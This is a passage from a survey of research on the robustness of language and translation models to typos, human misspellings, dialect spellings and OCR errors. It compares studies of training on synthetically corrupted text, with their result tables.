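On every dataset, the accuracies of T0-3B and LLaMA-7B add up to between 100% and 104%, as they would if T0-3B called almost every comment toxic and LLaMA-7B called almost none toxic. If so, about 80% of AdvCivil is toxic, compared with about 10% of the ordinary comments. A model that became less inclined to call comments toxic would then gain accuracy on the other three datasets and lose it on AdvCivil, whether or not it could read typos. This could explain much of the negative relation, because the comparison includes models that had barely begun training. It does not explain the fine-tuned T5, which is far more accurate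 than LLaMA-7B on AdvCivil but about as accurate on ordinary comments.

BOSS also shows that effective robustness is harder to calculate for text. The calculation requires a stable relation between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data, such as the nearly perfect line for ImageNetV2. When Yuan and colleagues tested models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, shifted accuracy first fell and then rose as ordinary accuracy improved, so using a single straight line would give misleading estimates of robustness for many of the models.

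### Four kinds of test on overlapping sets of models

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters and examined a few others. They ran four kinds of test:

- Out-of-domain tests use text from another source. In 14 pairs of training and test sets, at least one model scored above 90% on ordinary text and lost no more than three points on the other source.
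- CheckLists are collections of simple tests of particular skills, including coping with typos. All the models recognised duplicate questions with more than 89% accuracy, but one scored only 51% on the corresponding CheckList.
- Contrast sets contain slightly different examples with different correct answers. Gupta and colleagues used them mainly on one model, Flan-T5-11B, which rules out a comparison across models.
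- The adversarial attacks alter words or letters.

The 19 models were tested on both out-of-domain data and attacks, but the main analysis does not correlate the results. The usual attack scores would also be a poor basis for a correlation. One attack, TextFooler, appeared to succeed on 94.9% of the examples that a GPT-2 model had classified correctly. The figure fell to 6% when Gupta and colleagues counted only alterations that preserved the correct answer and escaped a detector. They had trained the detector on TextFooler, which makes the drop unusually large. Still, on a sentence-comparison task, about 40% of the alterations changed the correct answer for three of the five attacks.

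### Typos and social media posts

The closest text counterpart to the image study is *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024). Peters and Martins damaged between 10% and 100% of the words in sentences and measured how fast translation quality fell. They measured quality with COMET, a neural network that scores a translation by comparing it with the source and a human translation. The table shows the results for English-to-French translation. The last three columns give the estimated number of points each system would lose if every word contained the error.

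| System | Parameters | Score on clean text | Letters swapped | Neighbouring key | Letter doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 0.2 billion | 87.7 | 71.0 | 73.4 | 47.4 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 88.1 | 21.8 | 25.1 | 3.6 |
| Tower | 7 billion | 88.8 | 18.7 | 27.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | not public | 88.8 | 4.5 | 8.2 | 1.3 |

The systems are almost equally good on clean text, so their quality there can't explain the large differences on typos. Peters and Martins report that the systems that were more robust to typos also translated social media posts better. This supports the idea that robustness to generated typos can predict performance on informal writing. However, with only a handful of systems, the ordering is rough. Posts also don't necessarily contain many errors, so a system might translate them better because it handles slang better.

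The experiment by Ravichander and colleagues on generated and human typos suggests the same conclusion. Across their four models, the losses from the two kinds of typo have a correlation of 0.93, but four models are far too few for a reliable estimate.

Natural changes to text need not involve errors. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested 42 models on reading comprehension after replacing Wikipedia passages with versions that human editors had changed. Most of the edits improved the wording or added information. The 16 BERT-type models lost at most 1.5% of their overall score. The size of an edit had little or no relation to whether it caused a mistake, and its position mattered more. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the cases where all these models stayed right, compared with 34.5% of the cases where at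 least one went wrong.

Wu and colleagues also selected especially difficult edits and gave them to larger models. On one set, Falcon-40B lost 9.8% of its score and Falcon-7B lost 6.4%. On another, Falcon-40B lost 4.7% and Falcon-7B lost 28.3%. The first set has only 234 questions, and the two models' net losses on it differ by eight questions. With rankings this unstable, only a strong correlation between robustness to synthetic damage and robustness to natural edits would be visible. The paper does not compare these losses with losses from synthetic damage, but it suggests studying the relationship in future research.

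None of these text studies reports how robustness to corruption correlates with robustness to natural shifts across many models. The claim that one does not predict the other in language models therefore rests largely on studies of photographs.

### Shared causes

Even a strong correlation would not show that making a model more robust to typos makes it more robust to natural shifts. Here are four invented models, with the points each loses on two tests.

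| Model | Loss from generated typos | Loss on natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Small A | 30 | 20 |
| Small B | 34 | 18 |
| Large A | 10 | 8 |
| Large B | 14 | 6 |

Across all four models, robustness to typos and performance on natural text have a correlation of 0.94. But within each size, the model that is more robust to typos does worse on natural text. The overall correlation is positive because larger models do better on both. A developer who saw only that correlation might train a small model on typos and make it worse on natural text.

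Scale and pretraining data could both have this effect. The more robust translation systems in Peters and Martins's study are much larger than OPUS and were trained on more varied text, and the open ones used no technique designed for robustness. Size alone does not explain their advantage, because NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters was nearly as robust to swapped letters as the version with 3.3 billion, while M2M, another multilingual system with 1.2 billion, did almost as badly as OPUS. Awadalla and colleagues also found no strong relation between size and effective robustness within the BERT and GPT-2 families.

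The amount of data is not a sufficient explanation either. In the image study, one model trained on 300 times as much data as the standard models had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNetV2, while several others with extra data gained one or two points. The content of the data may matter more than the amount, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell.

Comparing two versions of a model that differ only in their training avoids the problem. Taori and colleagues describe a classifier trained on images with altered colour saturation. It lost 1% of its accuracy when the saturation changed, while the ordinary version lost 12%. On video, it lost 18% and the ordinary version lost 19%.

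## Training on corrupted text, tested on text with human errors

An experiment can show that training on corrupted text helps with human errors only if it tests the model on errors people made. Early experiments did not do this. Heigold and colleagues used the same few programs to corrupt both the training and the test text. Their model for labelling words with grammatical categories was about 95% accurate on clean English and about 80% accurate on corrupted English, and training on corrupted text brought the lower figure back above 90%. But the gains did not always carry over between types of corruption. Training on swapped letters raised accuracy on scrambled words by about ten points but slightly lowered it on words with randomly replaced letters. Gains from training on program-generated errors may therefore also fail to carry over to human errors.

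Two studies of machine translation then tested this on human misspellings and came to opposite conclusions.

### No benefit from swaps, scrambles and key slips

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, translated transcripts of TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. Their main model, charCNN, represents each word from its letters, using filters that respond to short letter sequences. They compiled lists of human misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and from essays by language learners. A program then replaced every word that had a listed misspelling, choosing at random if there were several. The errors are hybrid because people made them but a program inserted them. In the German test set, they changed 40% of the words.

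Belinkov and Bisk also made a corrupted copy of the training set for each kind of damage and trained on it instead of the clean one. The table gives BLEU scores for German.

| Training text | Clean test text | Test text with human errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 14.0 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 32.7 | 13.4 |
| Middle letters scrambled | 34.3 | 14.4 |
| All letters scrambled | 33.7 | 14.5 |
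| Neighbouring key pressed | 32.9 | 13.9 |
| Mix of scrambled words and key slips | 32.0 | 15.6 |
| Human errors | 25.8 | 34.6 |
| Mix of human errors, scrambled words and key slips | 31.3 | 31.6 |

Training on one kind of synthetic damage improved the model's score on text with that kind of damage. Training on key slips, for example, raised its score on them from 6.4 to 33.3. But training on any single kind of synthetic damage changed its score on human errors by no more than 0.7 points. Training on human errors raised that score to 34.6, almost as high as the ordinary model's score on clean text.

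That last result does not show that the model could handle human errors that were not in its training text, because the training and test errors came from the same list. The German list covers 1,344 words with an average of 2.5 misspellings each, or about 3,400 misspellings. The program replaced 37% of the 4 million words in the training text, so each misspelling appeared there about 440 times on average. The model could learn "Trozdem" (for "Trotzdem", "nevertheless") as it learns any other word. Belinkov and Bisk checked whether the shared list made the test easier, and found about the same share of unseen words in the misspelled test text as in the clean one, so the misspellings were about as familiar to the model as correct words normally are.

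The other two languages fit this explanation. The Czech list covers 6,036 words and the French one 65,156, which makes them harder to memorise. The models trained on human errors scored 21.6 in Czech and 36.0 in French, well below the 26.0 and 42.5 that ordinary models scored on clean text. But the lists also contain different kinds of error, so length may not be the only reason.

The fall in the German clean score, from 34.8 to 25.8, is also partly due to the experiment's design. The program replaced every occurrence of a listed word, so the training data rarely contained the correct spellings of words that make up more than a third of the running text, and correct German became out-of-distribution for the model. When half the sentences had scrambled words instead, the clean score was 32.4, even though scrambled sentences also contain few correct spellings. A model that has learned to ignore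 letter order can presumably process a correctly spelled word as just another arrangement.

To see why the synthetic errors had not helped, Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors by hand. About 34% were words spelled as they sound, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were missing letters, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren". The rest included wrong verb endings, swapped letters and extra letters. None of the four programs that generated the synthetic errors could produce missing letters or spellings based on sound.

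### Adding missing and extra letters

*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment with the same talks and languages, but used the human misspellings only for testing. In training, each word had a 60% chance of staying intact and a 10% chance of each of four errors: losing a letter, gaining a random letter, having a letter replaced by a random one, or having two neighbouring letters swapped. The program drew new errors on each pass through the data.

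| Source language | Words misspelled in the test | BLEU, clean training | BLEU, training with synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| German | 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 |
| German | 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 |
| German | 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 |
| French | 0% | 39.61 | 39.94 |
| French | 3.3% | 37.34 | 38.49 |
| French | 13.5% | 30.48 | 34.07 |
| French | 53.7% | 11.48 | 19.43 |
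| Czech | 0% | 27.48 | 27.09 |
| Czech | 1.6% | 26.63 | 26.51 |
| Czech | 6.1% | 24.31 | 24.91 |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.64 | 18.91 |

At the highest error rates, training with synthetic errors recovered 50% of the loss in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. The model never trained on the list, so memorising it cannot explain the recovery.

Training with synthetic errors helped little at low error rates. Interpolating linearly between the measured points, we estimate that it starts to help in German and Czech when about 2% of the words are misspelled. That is close to the rate of spelling errors that Flachs and colleagues counted in English learners' exam sentences, and about 50 times the rate on ordinary websites. In French, the training helped slightly even on clean text, though differences this small could be chance.

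Karpukhin and colleagues also trained some German models with only one kind of synthetic error and others with all but one kind. On the most heavily misspelled test text, the model trained without synthetic errors scored 12.5, and the model trained with all four kinds scored 23.3.

| Kind of error | Score with only this kind | Score with the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Letter deleted | 17.4 | 15.0 |
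| Letter inserted | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| Letters swapped | 14.0 | 23.1 |
| Letter replaced | 12.0 | 20.2 |

Deletion was the most useful kind of corruption. Training on it alone worked better than training on the other three kinds combined, although those damaged three times as many words. The kinds also interacted. Training on replaced letters alone slightly hurt performance, but removing them from the full mix lowered it by three points.

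The two studies most likely disagree because they used different types of errors. Belinkov and Bisk tried swaps, scrambles and replaced letters, but not deletion or insertion. The table shows that with only swaps or only replaced letters, Karpukhin and colleagues saw changes of +1.6 and −0.5 points, which is not far from the earlier null results. Other differences could also explain the disagreement. Belinkov and Bisk corrupted nearly every word that was long enough and reused one fixed copy of the corrupted text, while Karpukhin and colleagues left most words intact, kept generating new errors, and used a transformer, a newer type of network. Neither study varied these things one at a time.

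It is less clear why deletion helps so much. Karpukhin and colleagues conjecture that deleting or inserting a letter shifts the letters after it, which forces the model's filters to tolerate unexpected distances. A simpler explanation is that people leave letters out, as they did in a third of the German sample. That explanation may also hold for French, where the ranking was similar. Most of the human errors in French are wrong accents, confused homophones and wrong verb endings, but writers who get a verb ending wrong often add or drop a silent letter.

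### Why Reddit posts did not improve

Inserted misspellings imitate only some of the irregularities in human writing. *MTNT* (Michel and Neubig, 2018) provides a more natural test, using Reddit comments with professional translations. Training on text with synthetic errors barely changed BLEU scores on these comments, which went from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English.

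Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that misspellings are a small part of what makes Reddit posts difficult. The posts also contain new names, foreign words, emoticons and shortened forms such as "catho" for "catholique", which mild letter noise would not produce. Michel and Neubig likewise argue that the scrambled letters and word-by-word replacement used in earlier work do not cover the peculiarities of internet language.

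The flat result is poor evidence that synthetic errors fail to prepare a model for human typos, because the collection contains few misspellings. Peters and Martins cite an estimate that 2.18% of its English words are misspelled. In the table above, the German model gained only 0.2 points at a similar error rate of 2.4%, and the French model gained 1.2 points at 3.3%. Even if the training covered every kind of misspelling on Reddit, we should expect a gain of a point at most.

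Training on text with human errors did help. Peters and Martins fine-tuned two translation systems on the Reddit collection's training set, which raised their English-to-French COMET scores from 77.5 to 79.4 and from 79.2 to 80.9. A model trained on such text also learns its slang and subject matter, so the gain cannot be credited to the misspellings.

### Error rates taken from human writing

*Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava, Popel and colleagues, 2021) objects that researchers had been choosing the amount and type of synthetic errors arbitrarily. Its program, KaziText, estimates both from texts in which annotators have corrected people's mistakes. It covers eight types: missing accents, wrong capitals, misspellings, wrong prefixes or suffixes, punctuation, spacing, word order, and common substitutions such as "a" for "the". It also measures how much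 the error rate varies between sentences. KaziText then draws an error rate for each new sentence and adds errors to match, so some sentences stay almost clean while others get many mistakes.

The rates vary greatly between groups of writers.

| Language | Writers | Tokens with an error |
|---|---|---|
| English | Native-speaking students | 4.7% |
| English | Learners, three collections | 6.6%, 11.5% and 11.7% |
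| Czech | Native-speaking students | 5.8% |
| Czech | Native speakers in web discussions | 15.6% |
| Czech | Children and teenagers of the Romani minority | 20.3% |
| Czech | Learners | 22.1% |
| German | Learners | 16.8% |
| Russian | Learners and heritage speakers | 6.4% |

These figures include grammar and punctuation, so they are much higher than counts of spelling errors alone. Some of the "errors" are deliberate, since Czechs often leave out accents when they write informally.

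Náplava and colleagues conclude that the amount of noise matters far more than the mix of types, whereas Heigold and colleagues found that a mismatch in type could matter more than one in amount. The two studies made different comparisons. Náplava and colleagues compared groups of writers who all make the same eight types of error in different proportions, and looked mainly at how much the errors hurt the performance of a model trained on clean text. Heigold and colleagues trained on one type of artificial noise and tested on another. Their types, such as swapped letters and random replacements, have much less in common than the mistakes of two groups of Czech writers.

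The most informative test in either study of human errors is a set of 2,223 Czech sentences that people typed into the translation site reverso.net. Each sentence comes with a corrected version and a human translation into English. The corrected versions make it possible to separate the effect of these natural errors from that of the subject matter. Náplava and colleagues released the set in 2021, though Peters and Martins wrote in 2024 that they knew of no such collection.

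They compared a Czech-to-English system trained on clean text with one trained for the same number of steps on a mixture of the original text and text corrupted by KaziText. They also tried running the input through a grammar corrector before translating it with the system trained on clean text.

| System | BLEU, sentences as typed | BLEU, corrected sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text | 43.3 | 50.9 |
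| Trained on the mixture | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| Grammar corrector, then the clean-trained system | 44.1 | 50.4 |

The users' errors cost the ordinary system 7.6 points, and training on the mixture recovered 3.7 of them, or about half.

### How much of the input has to be noisy

Training on the mixture gains 3.7 points on sentences as typed and loses 0.4 on corrected ones. If a share s of a translator's input resembles the typed sentences and the rest resembles the corrected ones, the training breaks even when

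3.7 s = 0.4 (1 − s), so s = 0.4 / 4.1, or about 10%.

This is only a rough guide. BLEU pools the matching word sequences over a whole test set before computing a score, so the score for a blend of two sets can differ from the weighted average of their scores. The result also depends heavily on the small loss of 0.4 points, which another training run might change. The break-even share would be 5% with a loss of 0.2 points and 18% with a loss of 0.8.

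The figure s is the share of sentences that are as faulty as those on reverso.net, not the share of misspelled words. Náplava and colleagues also measured the threshold in words, using generated errors in several tasks. The systems built to cope with noise began to outperform the ordinary ones at error rates of about 5% of tokens or lower. Text for a system that translates edited news articles would fall below both thresholds. Text for one that translates web discussions like the Czech ones, which have errors in 15.6% of tokens, would be well above both.

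Whether to train on errors or correct them first depends on the task. For translation, which has plenty of training data, Náplava and colleagues got better results from training on the mixture. For grammatical analysis and finding names in text, where labelled data are scarce, the corrector worked better. They had expected this, reasoning that a model with few examples struggles to learn the task and how to correct errors at the same time. The comparisons outside translation used generated errors. Correction also works better in some languages than in others. When Belinkov and Bisk ran Google's spell-checker on text with inserted human errors, Google Translate's score rose from 18.6 to 25.0 for German but fell from 12.3 to 11.2 for Czech, where the spell-checker often offered a long list of possible word forms.

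### Correctors trained on generated errors

Generated errors are particularly well suited to training correctors because the original text provides the right answer. The main risk is that the program that adds the errors produces a valid phrase, such as "order form", and so teaches the corrector to change correct text.

Náplava and colleagues describe two ways to make extra training data for grammar correctors. One is to sample errors at rates estimated from annotated writing. The other is to train a translation model to turn correct sentences into faulty ones, which can produce good errors but requires many real examples.

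Peters and Martins tested a spelling corrector on both generated and human errors. To build it, they fine-tuned mT5, a pretrained model with 1.2 billion parameters, on sentences with misspellings added by a program. When generated typos damaged at least half the words, the corrector raised the score of OPUS, an older translation system, by more than 40 COMET points. It did almost no harm on clean text. But on Reddit posts, which contained human errors, it lowered the scores of all four translation systems by 1.1 to 1.3 points. For Tower, one of the four, it improved the translations of 29% of the posts and worsened 35%.

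Peters and Martins blame the unfamiliar kind of text and the shortage of errors to fix. The shortage would also explain why the grammar corrector brought a small gain, 0.8 BLEU points, on reverso.net's more error-ridden sentences. None of these results shows what a corrector learned from generated errors as opposed to real text.

Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts scanned pages into text, allows a cleaner comparison of synthetic and real training data. A machine makes OCR errors, but they are natural in the sense that nobody designed them. In *Scrambled text*, Bourne (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to correct 91 scanned articles from 19th-century periodicals.

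For the synthetic training set, GPT-4o wrote 11,000 texts in the style of the period, and a program corrupted them. The program had learned from real scans how often each character stays unchanged, disappears, turns into another character or gains an extra one after it. Bourne could make the damage lighter or heavier by changing the probability that a character stays unchanged.

The model trained on this text got 12% of characters and 26% of words wrong, fewer than any of the models trained on real scans. Claude Opus, a much larger model that Bourne did not fine-tune, got 7% and 15% wrong. But on the more heavily damaged half of the articles, the synthetic training data came third, and a collection of 600 real newspaper articles, which had been the least useful on the other half, came first.

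The comparison favours the synthetic data in several ways. The synthetic training examples were 200 tokens long, against a median of 26 for the 600 newspaper articles, and Bourne found that longer examples work better. The other two real collections contain only 52,000 and 18,000 words. Bourne also tried 46 versions of the synthetic noise on the same test articles and could see which did best. The result shows that a large supply of synthetic text can beat a small or awkwardly divided supply of real text, but not that a synthetic error is as instructive as a real one. The method also still needed real errors, because the corruption program learned its error patterns from the three real collections.

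Bourne's results on how much to corrupt the training text agree with those from translation. Corrupting 5% to 20% of characters worked well for most articles, and too little corruption was better than too much. For lightly damaged articles, the best rates were at the bottom of that range.

### Search queries with real typos

Search engines receive many misspelled queries, and a query is too short for the other words to make up for a misspelled one. Most training experiments in this field also test on generated typos. In *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2022) traced dense retrievers' failures on misspelled queries to the way BERT's tokenizer splits the misspelled words. They also provided DL-typo, a test set of 60 real misspelled queries with manual corrections.

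*Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues, 2023) used it to compare several ways of training search models on generated typos. These models turn queries and passages into vectors and look for the passages closest to a query. Plain augmentation trains the model to match a misspelled query to the same passage as the original query. Self-teaching, a form of consistency regularisation, turns the similarities between a query and the passages into a probability distribution, and penalises the model when misspelling the query changes this distribution. Dual self-teaching, the method the paper proposes, also does this in the other direction, from passages to queries, to keep the vectors of different queries apart.

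The table gives the mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the results, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. CharacterBERT is a version of BERT that reads words letter by letter.

| Model and training | Generated typos | Originals | Real typos | Corrected by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, clean queries only | 0.143 | 0.331 | 0.431 | 0.873 |
| BERT, plain augmentation | 0.227 | 0.334 | 0.530 | 0.806 |
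| BERT, self-teaching | 0.237 | 0.333 | 0.525 | 0.852 |
| BERT, dual self-teaching | 0.260 | 0.336 | 0.558 | 0.833 |
| CharacterBERT, clean queries only | 0.162 | 0.321 | 0.376 | 0.832 |
| CharacterBERT, plain augmentation | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.578 | 0.783 |
| CharacterBERT, self-teaching | 0.274 | 0.332 | 0.619 | 0.810 |
| CharacterBERT, dual self-teaching | 0.288 | 0.332 | 0.742 | 0.854 |

Every method helped with real typos, but tests on generated typos overstate the benefit for BERT. With BERT, plain augmentation closed 45% of the performance gap between misspelled and original queries when the typos were generated, but only 22% when they were real. Dual self-teaching closed 62% of the gap for generated typos and 29% for real ones. With CharacterBERT, plain augmentation closed 60% of the gap for generated typos and 44% for real ones, while dual self-teaching closed about 80% for both.

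Sixty queries are too few to measure small differences reliably. If the first relevant passage moves from first to second place for just eight of them, the average score changes by 0.067, the same amount BERT lost on the corrected queries under plain augmentation. That training did no harm on the 6,980 original queries in the larger test. Sixty queries are also too few to show whether consistency training is better than plain augmentation, since self-teaching had a clear lead with CharacterBERT but none with BERT.

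### Requests to a booking assistant

Krone, Sengupta and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise*, tested BERT on ATIS, a collection of requests for flight information. One ATIS task is to mark the words that give details such as the city or the time of day. For the misspelling test, a program replaced 15% of the words in the test requests with misspellings from a list of human misspellings. For other kinds of variation, trained staff rewrote the test requests. Programs generated all the variants used in training. The table gives F1 scores for marking the details.

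| Variation in the test | Clean training | Training with generated variants |
|---|---|---|
| Human misspellings, inserted by a program | 87.0 | 94.3 |
| Abbreviations, written by people | 75.9 | 89.1 |
| Synonyms, chosen by people | 86.6 | 90.2 |
| Paraphrases, written by people | 86.7 | 86.8 |

BERT scored 95.6 on the original requests. The training lowered that score by only 0.1 and recovered almost all the points BERT lost on misspelled requests. The generator used the keyboard layout and error probabilities taken from real misspellings, so it was more realistic than the random edits in the first translation studies.

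Training on paraphrases, which were made by translating requests into Chinese and back, did not help. Training on abbreviations helped more when the generated data covered more of the abbreviations in the test. In ATIS, it contained only 40% of them, and the model remained clearly worse at recognising the purpose of a request when it was abbreviated. In a second dataset, Snips, the coverage was 74% and the gap closed. As with the German misspellings, some of the benefit may come from the same strings appearing in both training and test.

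Krone and colleagues also added misspellings to BERT's pretraining text, hoping that one round of noisy pretraining would help with every later task. This raised the F1 score on misspelled Snips requests by 0.7 points but did not improve the score on ATIS. The trial was modest, with 9,500 extra steps and misspellings in 5% of the words, compared with 20% in fine-tuning.

### Dialects

Dialect spellings can look like errors to a model trained on the standard language, although they are not. Aepli and Sennrich (2021), in *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Transfer Between Closely Related Languages*, trained models to label parts of speech in one language and tested them on a related one, without any labelled examples from the second. They deleted, inserted or replaced one random letter in 15% of the training words. They also tried varying only how the tokenizer splits words. The table gives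 the accuracy of a multilingual BERT for nine of their 13 language pairs.

| Trained on → tested on | Ordinary training | Varied splitting | Letter noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| German → Swiss German | 73.1 | 76.5 | 77.1 |
| Finnish → Livvi | 69.3 | 69.7 | 73.0 |
| Finnish → Karelian | 72.4 | 76.4 | 79.2 |
| Swedish → Faroese | 84.8 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| Icelandic → Faroese | 85.9 | 86.8 | 87.4 |
| French → Old French | 63.4 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
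| French → Karelian | 59.5 | 62.3 | 64.5 |
| German → Karelian | 57.5 | 57.5 | 55.7 |
| German → Old French | 44.1 | 39.2 | 38.3 |

Letter noise helped in all six pairs of closely related languages, by 3.7 points on average. Varying how text was split into tokens gave a gain of 2.2 points on its own, so more than half of the benefit may have come from the model getting used to unfamiliar tokens. Between distant languages, letter noise was as likely to hurt as to help.

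Random letters do not imitate Swiss German, but Aepli and Sennrich saw little difference when they tried more linguistically motivated replacements. They suggest that noise helps because a model trained only on clean German learns that an unknown word is probably a name or a foreign word. For example, the Swiss German article "d" (German "die") occurs in the German training data only as a French word, so the model labels it as foreign. A model trained with noise relies more on the surrounding words and more often recognises "d" as an article.

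Training with noise helped a German-only BERT about as much as further pretraining on real dialect text. The model labelled 50.7% of Swiss German words correctly after ordinary training, 72.8% after training with noise, and 72.1% after further pretraining on Swiss German web text without noise. Combining noise with the further pretraining gave 82.1%.

*Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer to Dialects* (2023) tested letter noise on three sentence-level tasks, each with a different source language, and found that it suited only one. How well it worked depended on the task and on how much vocabulary the source and target languages shared. *DialUp!* (2025) uses more structured noise for translation. It chooses changes to sounds, word endings and whole words at random, then applies each change throughout the text, producing an artificial dialect with regular differences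 from the standard language.

### Large models in 2025 and 2026

The experiments above mostly used models that performed much worse on misspelled text. Larger models lose less quality, even without training on synthetic errors. Peters and Martins showed this on natural errors using tweets from MultiLexNorm, which pairs each tweet with a hand-cleaned version. In the English tweets, 6.9% of the words needed changing. German translations of the original tweets had lower estimated quality than translations of the cleaned ones, by 6.5 points with OPUS, 2.7 with NLLB, 1.7 with Tower and 1.2 with GPT-3.5.

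When human errors cause a smaller loss, training on corrupted text can recover less, so more of the input must be noisy for the training to break even. Suppose human errors lower a stronger translator's score by 1.5 BLEU points instead of 7.6, and training on a mixture again recovers half of that loss and lowers the score on clean text by 0.4 points. The break-even share of noisy input is then 0.4 / (0.75 + 0.4), or about 35% instead of 10%.

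Pretraining data may already make language models more robust to human errors. *When Claims Evolve* (2025), which tests systems for matching social media claims with fact-checks, found that text representations from large language models were more robust to dialect and social media typos than those based on BERT or T5. The paper suggests that this is because the larger models were trained on more social media text, and the older ones on more standardised writing. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) likewise found a much wider gap between the two families of search model on misspelled queries than on some other kinds of rewording, although a program generated its typos.

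Later training may undo part of this advantage. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* finds that instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, improves results on clean text but may make a model more vulnerable to typos. If so, the instruction-tuning examples would be an obvious place to add errors.

Few researchers have tried such remedies on large models. Sperduti and Moreo noted in 2025 that papers on misspellings had become rarer since large language models appeared, and that new methods for handling them were lacking, probably because experiments on these models are expensive. Recent work has put more effort into realistic tests. *PersonalQuery-Benchmark* (2026) profiles each user's writing errors from their earlier texts and corrupts search queries to match. This applies the approach of Náplava and colleagues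 to individual writers instead of groups, but so far only to test search systems, not to train them.

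## Training on corrupted text, tested on clean text

Developers also corrupt training text hoping the model will do better on clean text. This has some theoretical support when data is scarce, because noise can act as a penalty that limits overfitting.

Reports that training on corrupted text "improves performance" can refer to any of three gains. For example, a classifier trained on film reviews may become more accurate on other clean film reviews, on clean text from a new source such as restaurant reviews, or on corrupted film reviews. A method can produce one of these gains while reducing accuracy elsewhere. In the translation experiments, large gains on misspelled text often came with small losses on clean text.

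### Random word edits

Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, proposed a form of plain augmentation called easy data augmentation. For each altered copy of a sentence, a program makes one of four kinds of edit:

- It replaces some words with synonyms.
- It inserts synonyms of words in the sentence at random positions.
- It swaps pairs of words.
- It deletes each word with a fixed probability.

In one example, deleting words leaves "A sad, superior human out on the roads of life", which no longer mentions the comedy that the original sentence was about.

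Wei and Zou tested two older kinds of network, recurrent and convolutional, on five classification tasks, such as judging sentiment and sorting questions by type. On clean text from the same source, the edits raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 79.9% with 500 training examples, and from 87.8% to 88.6% with the full datasets. Changing about 10% of the words worked well for all four edits, but deleting up to half of them severely hurt accuracy.

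Wei and Zou checked whether their edits preserved the labels by running the edited sentences through a network trained on clean text. The network's internal representations of the edited sentences stayed close to those of the originals. This is weak evidence, because a network that is insensitive to a missing "not" would also represent the two sentences similarly.

The gains did not carry over to a larger set of reviews. *SSMBA* (Ng, Cho and Ghassemi, 2020) compared its own method with easy data augmentation. On reviews from the same source as the training data, easy data augmentation lowered accuracy in all eight combinations of dataset and network. Average accuracy fell from 70.2% to 67.6% for recurrent networks and from 71.7% to 69.1% for convolutional ones. Each training set had at least 25,000 reviews, so there was less overfitting to prevent. Most of the tasks also required predicting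 a rating from one to five stars, and a small edit can change the correct rating more easily than it can turn a positive review negative.

Realistic edits do not seem to be necessary for the gains on small datasets. In *AEDA*, Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021) only inserted punctuation marks at random positions, and reported higher accuracy than with easy data augmentation on all five datasets they tried. People don't normally punctuate this way, but the insertions keep every word in its original order. Karimi et al. argue that deleting words removes information and so misleads the network.

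### Why pretraining can replace augmentation

Wei and Zou warned that their edits might not help pretrained models much. In *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020) tested the same four edits with BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on six datasets. They also tested back-translation, which paraphrases a sentence by translating it into another language and back. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, using the better of the two methods. The first two rows are Wei and Zou's results, which cover only the word edits and a partly different group of datasets.

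| Model | 500 examples | 2,000 examples | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | +3.8 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Convolutional network | +2.1 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| BERT | +1.13 | +0.82 | +0.61 |
| XLNet | +0.56 | +0.22 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | −0.14 | +0.02 | +0.03 |

Even these small gains may overstate the benefit of augmentation. The two augmentation methods together received twice as many tuning trials as ordinary training, so the better of them should have scored slightly higher even if neither helped. For RoBERTa, ordinary training was significantly better in 28% of the comparisons.

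Longpre and colleagues suggest that pretraining already provides what the edits are meant to add. Suppose the 500 training reviews include "sad" but not "lamentable". A network without pretraining learns nothing about "lamentable" until synonym replacement puts it into a review labelled negative. A pretrained model has already been trained on both words in many similar contexts, so it can apply what it learns about "sad" to "lamentable". XLNet and RoBERTa had more pretraining than BERT, which would explain why they gained less.

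To test this idea, Longpre and colleagues examined film reviews that a recurrent network classified correctly only with augmentation but RoBERTa classified correctly without it. Per 100 reviews, this group contained 206 words that occurred nowhere else in the dataset, compared with 116 in random samples. Augmentation and pretraining therefore seem to help with some of the same difficulties, such as rare words. But the three pretrained models differ in design and training method, so comparing them does not prove that the amount of pretraining is responsible.

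BERT gained more than 2% on MNLI, a dataset in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Longpre and colleagues speculate that models learn misleading shortcuts from MNLI, such as relying on the word "not", and that random edits weaken these shortcuts. XLNet and RoBERTa mostly lost accuracy on MNLI.

### Consistency training with few labels

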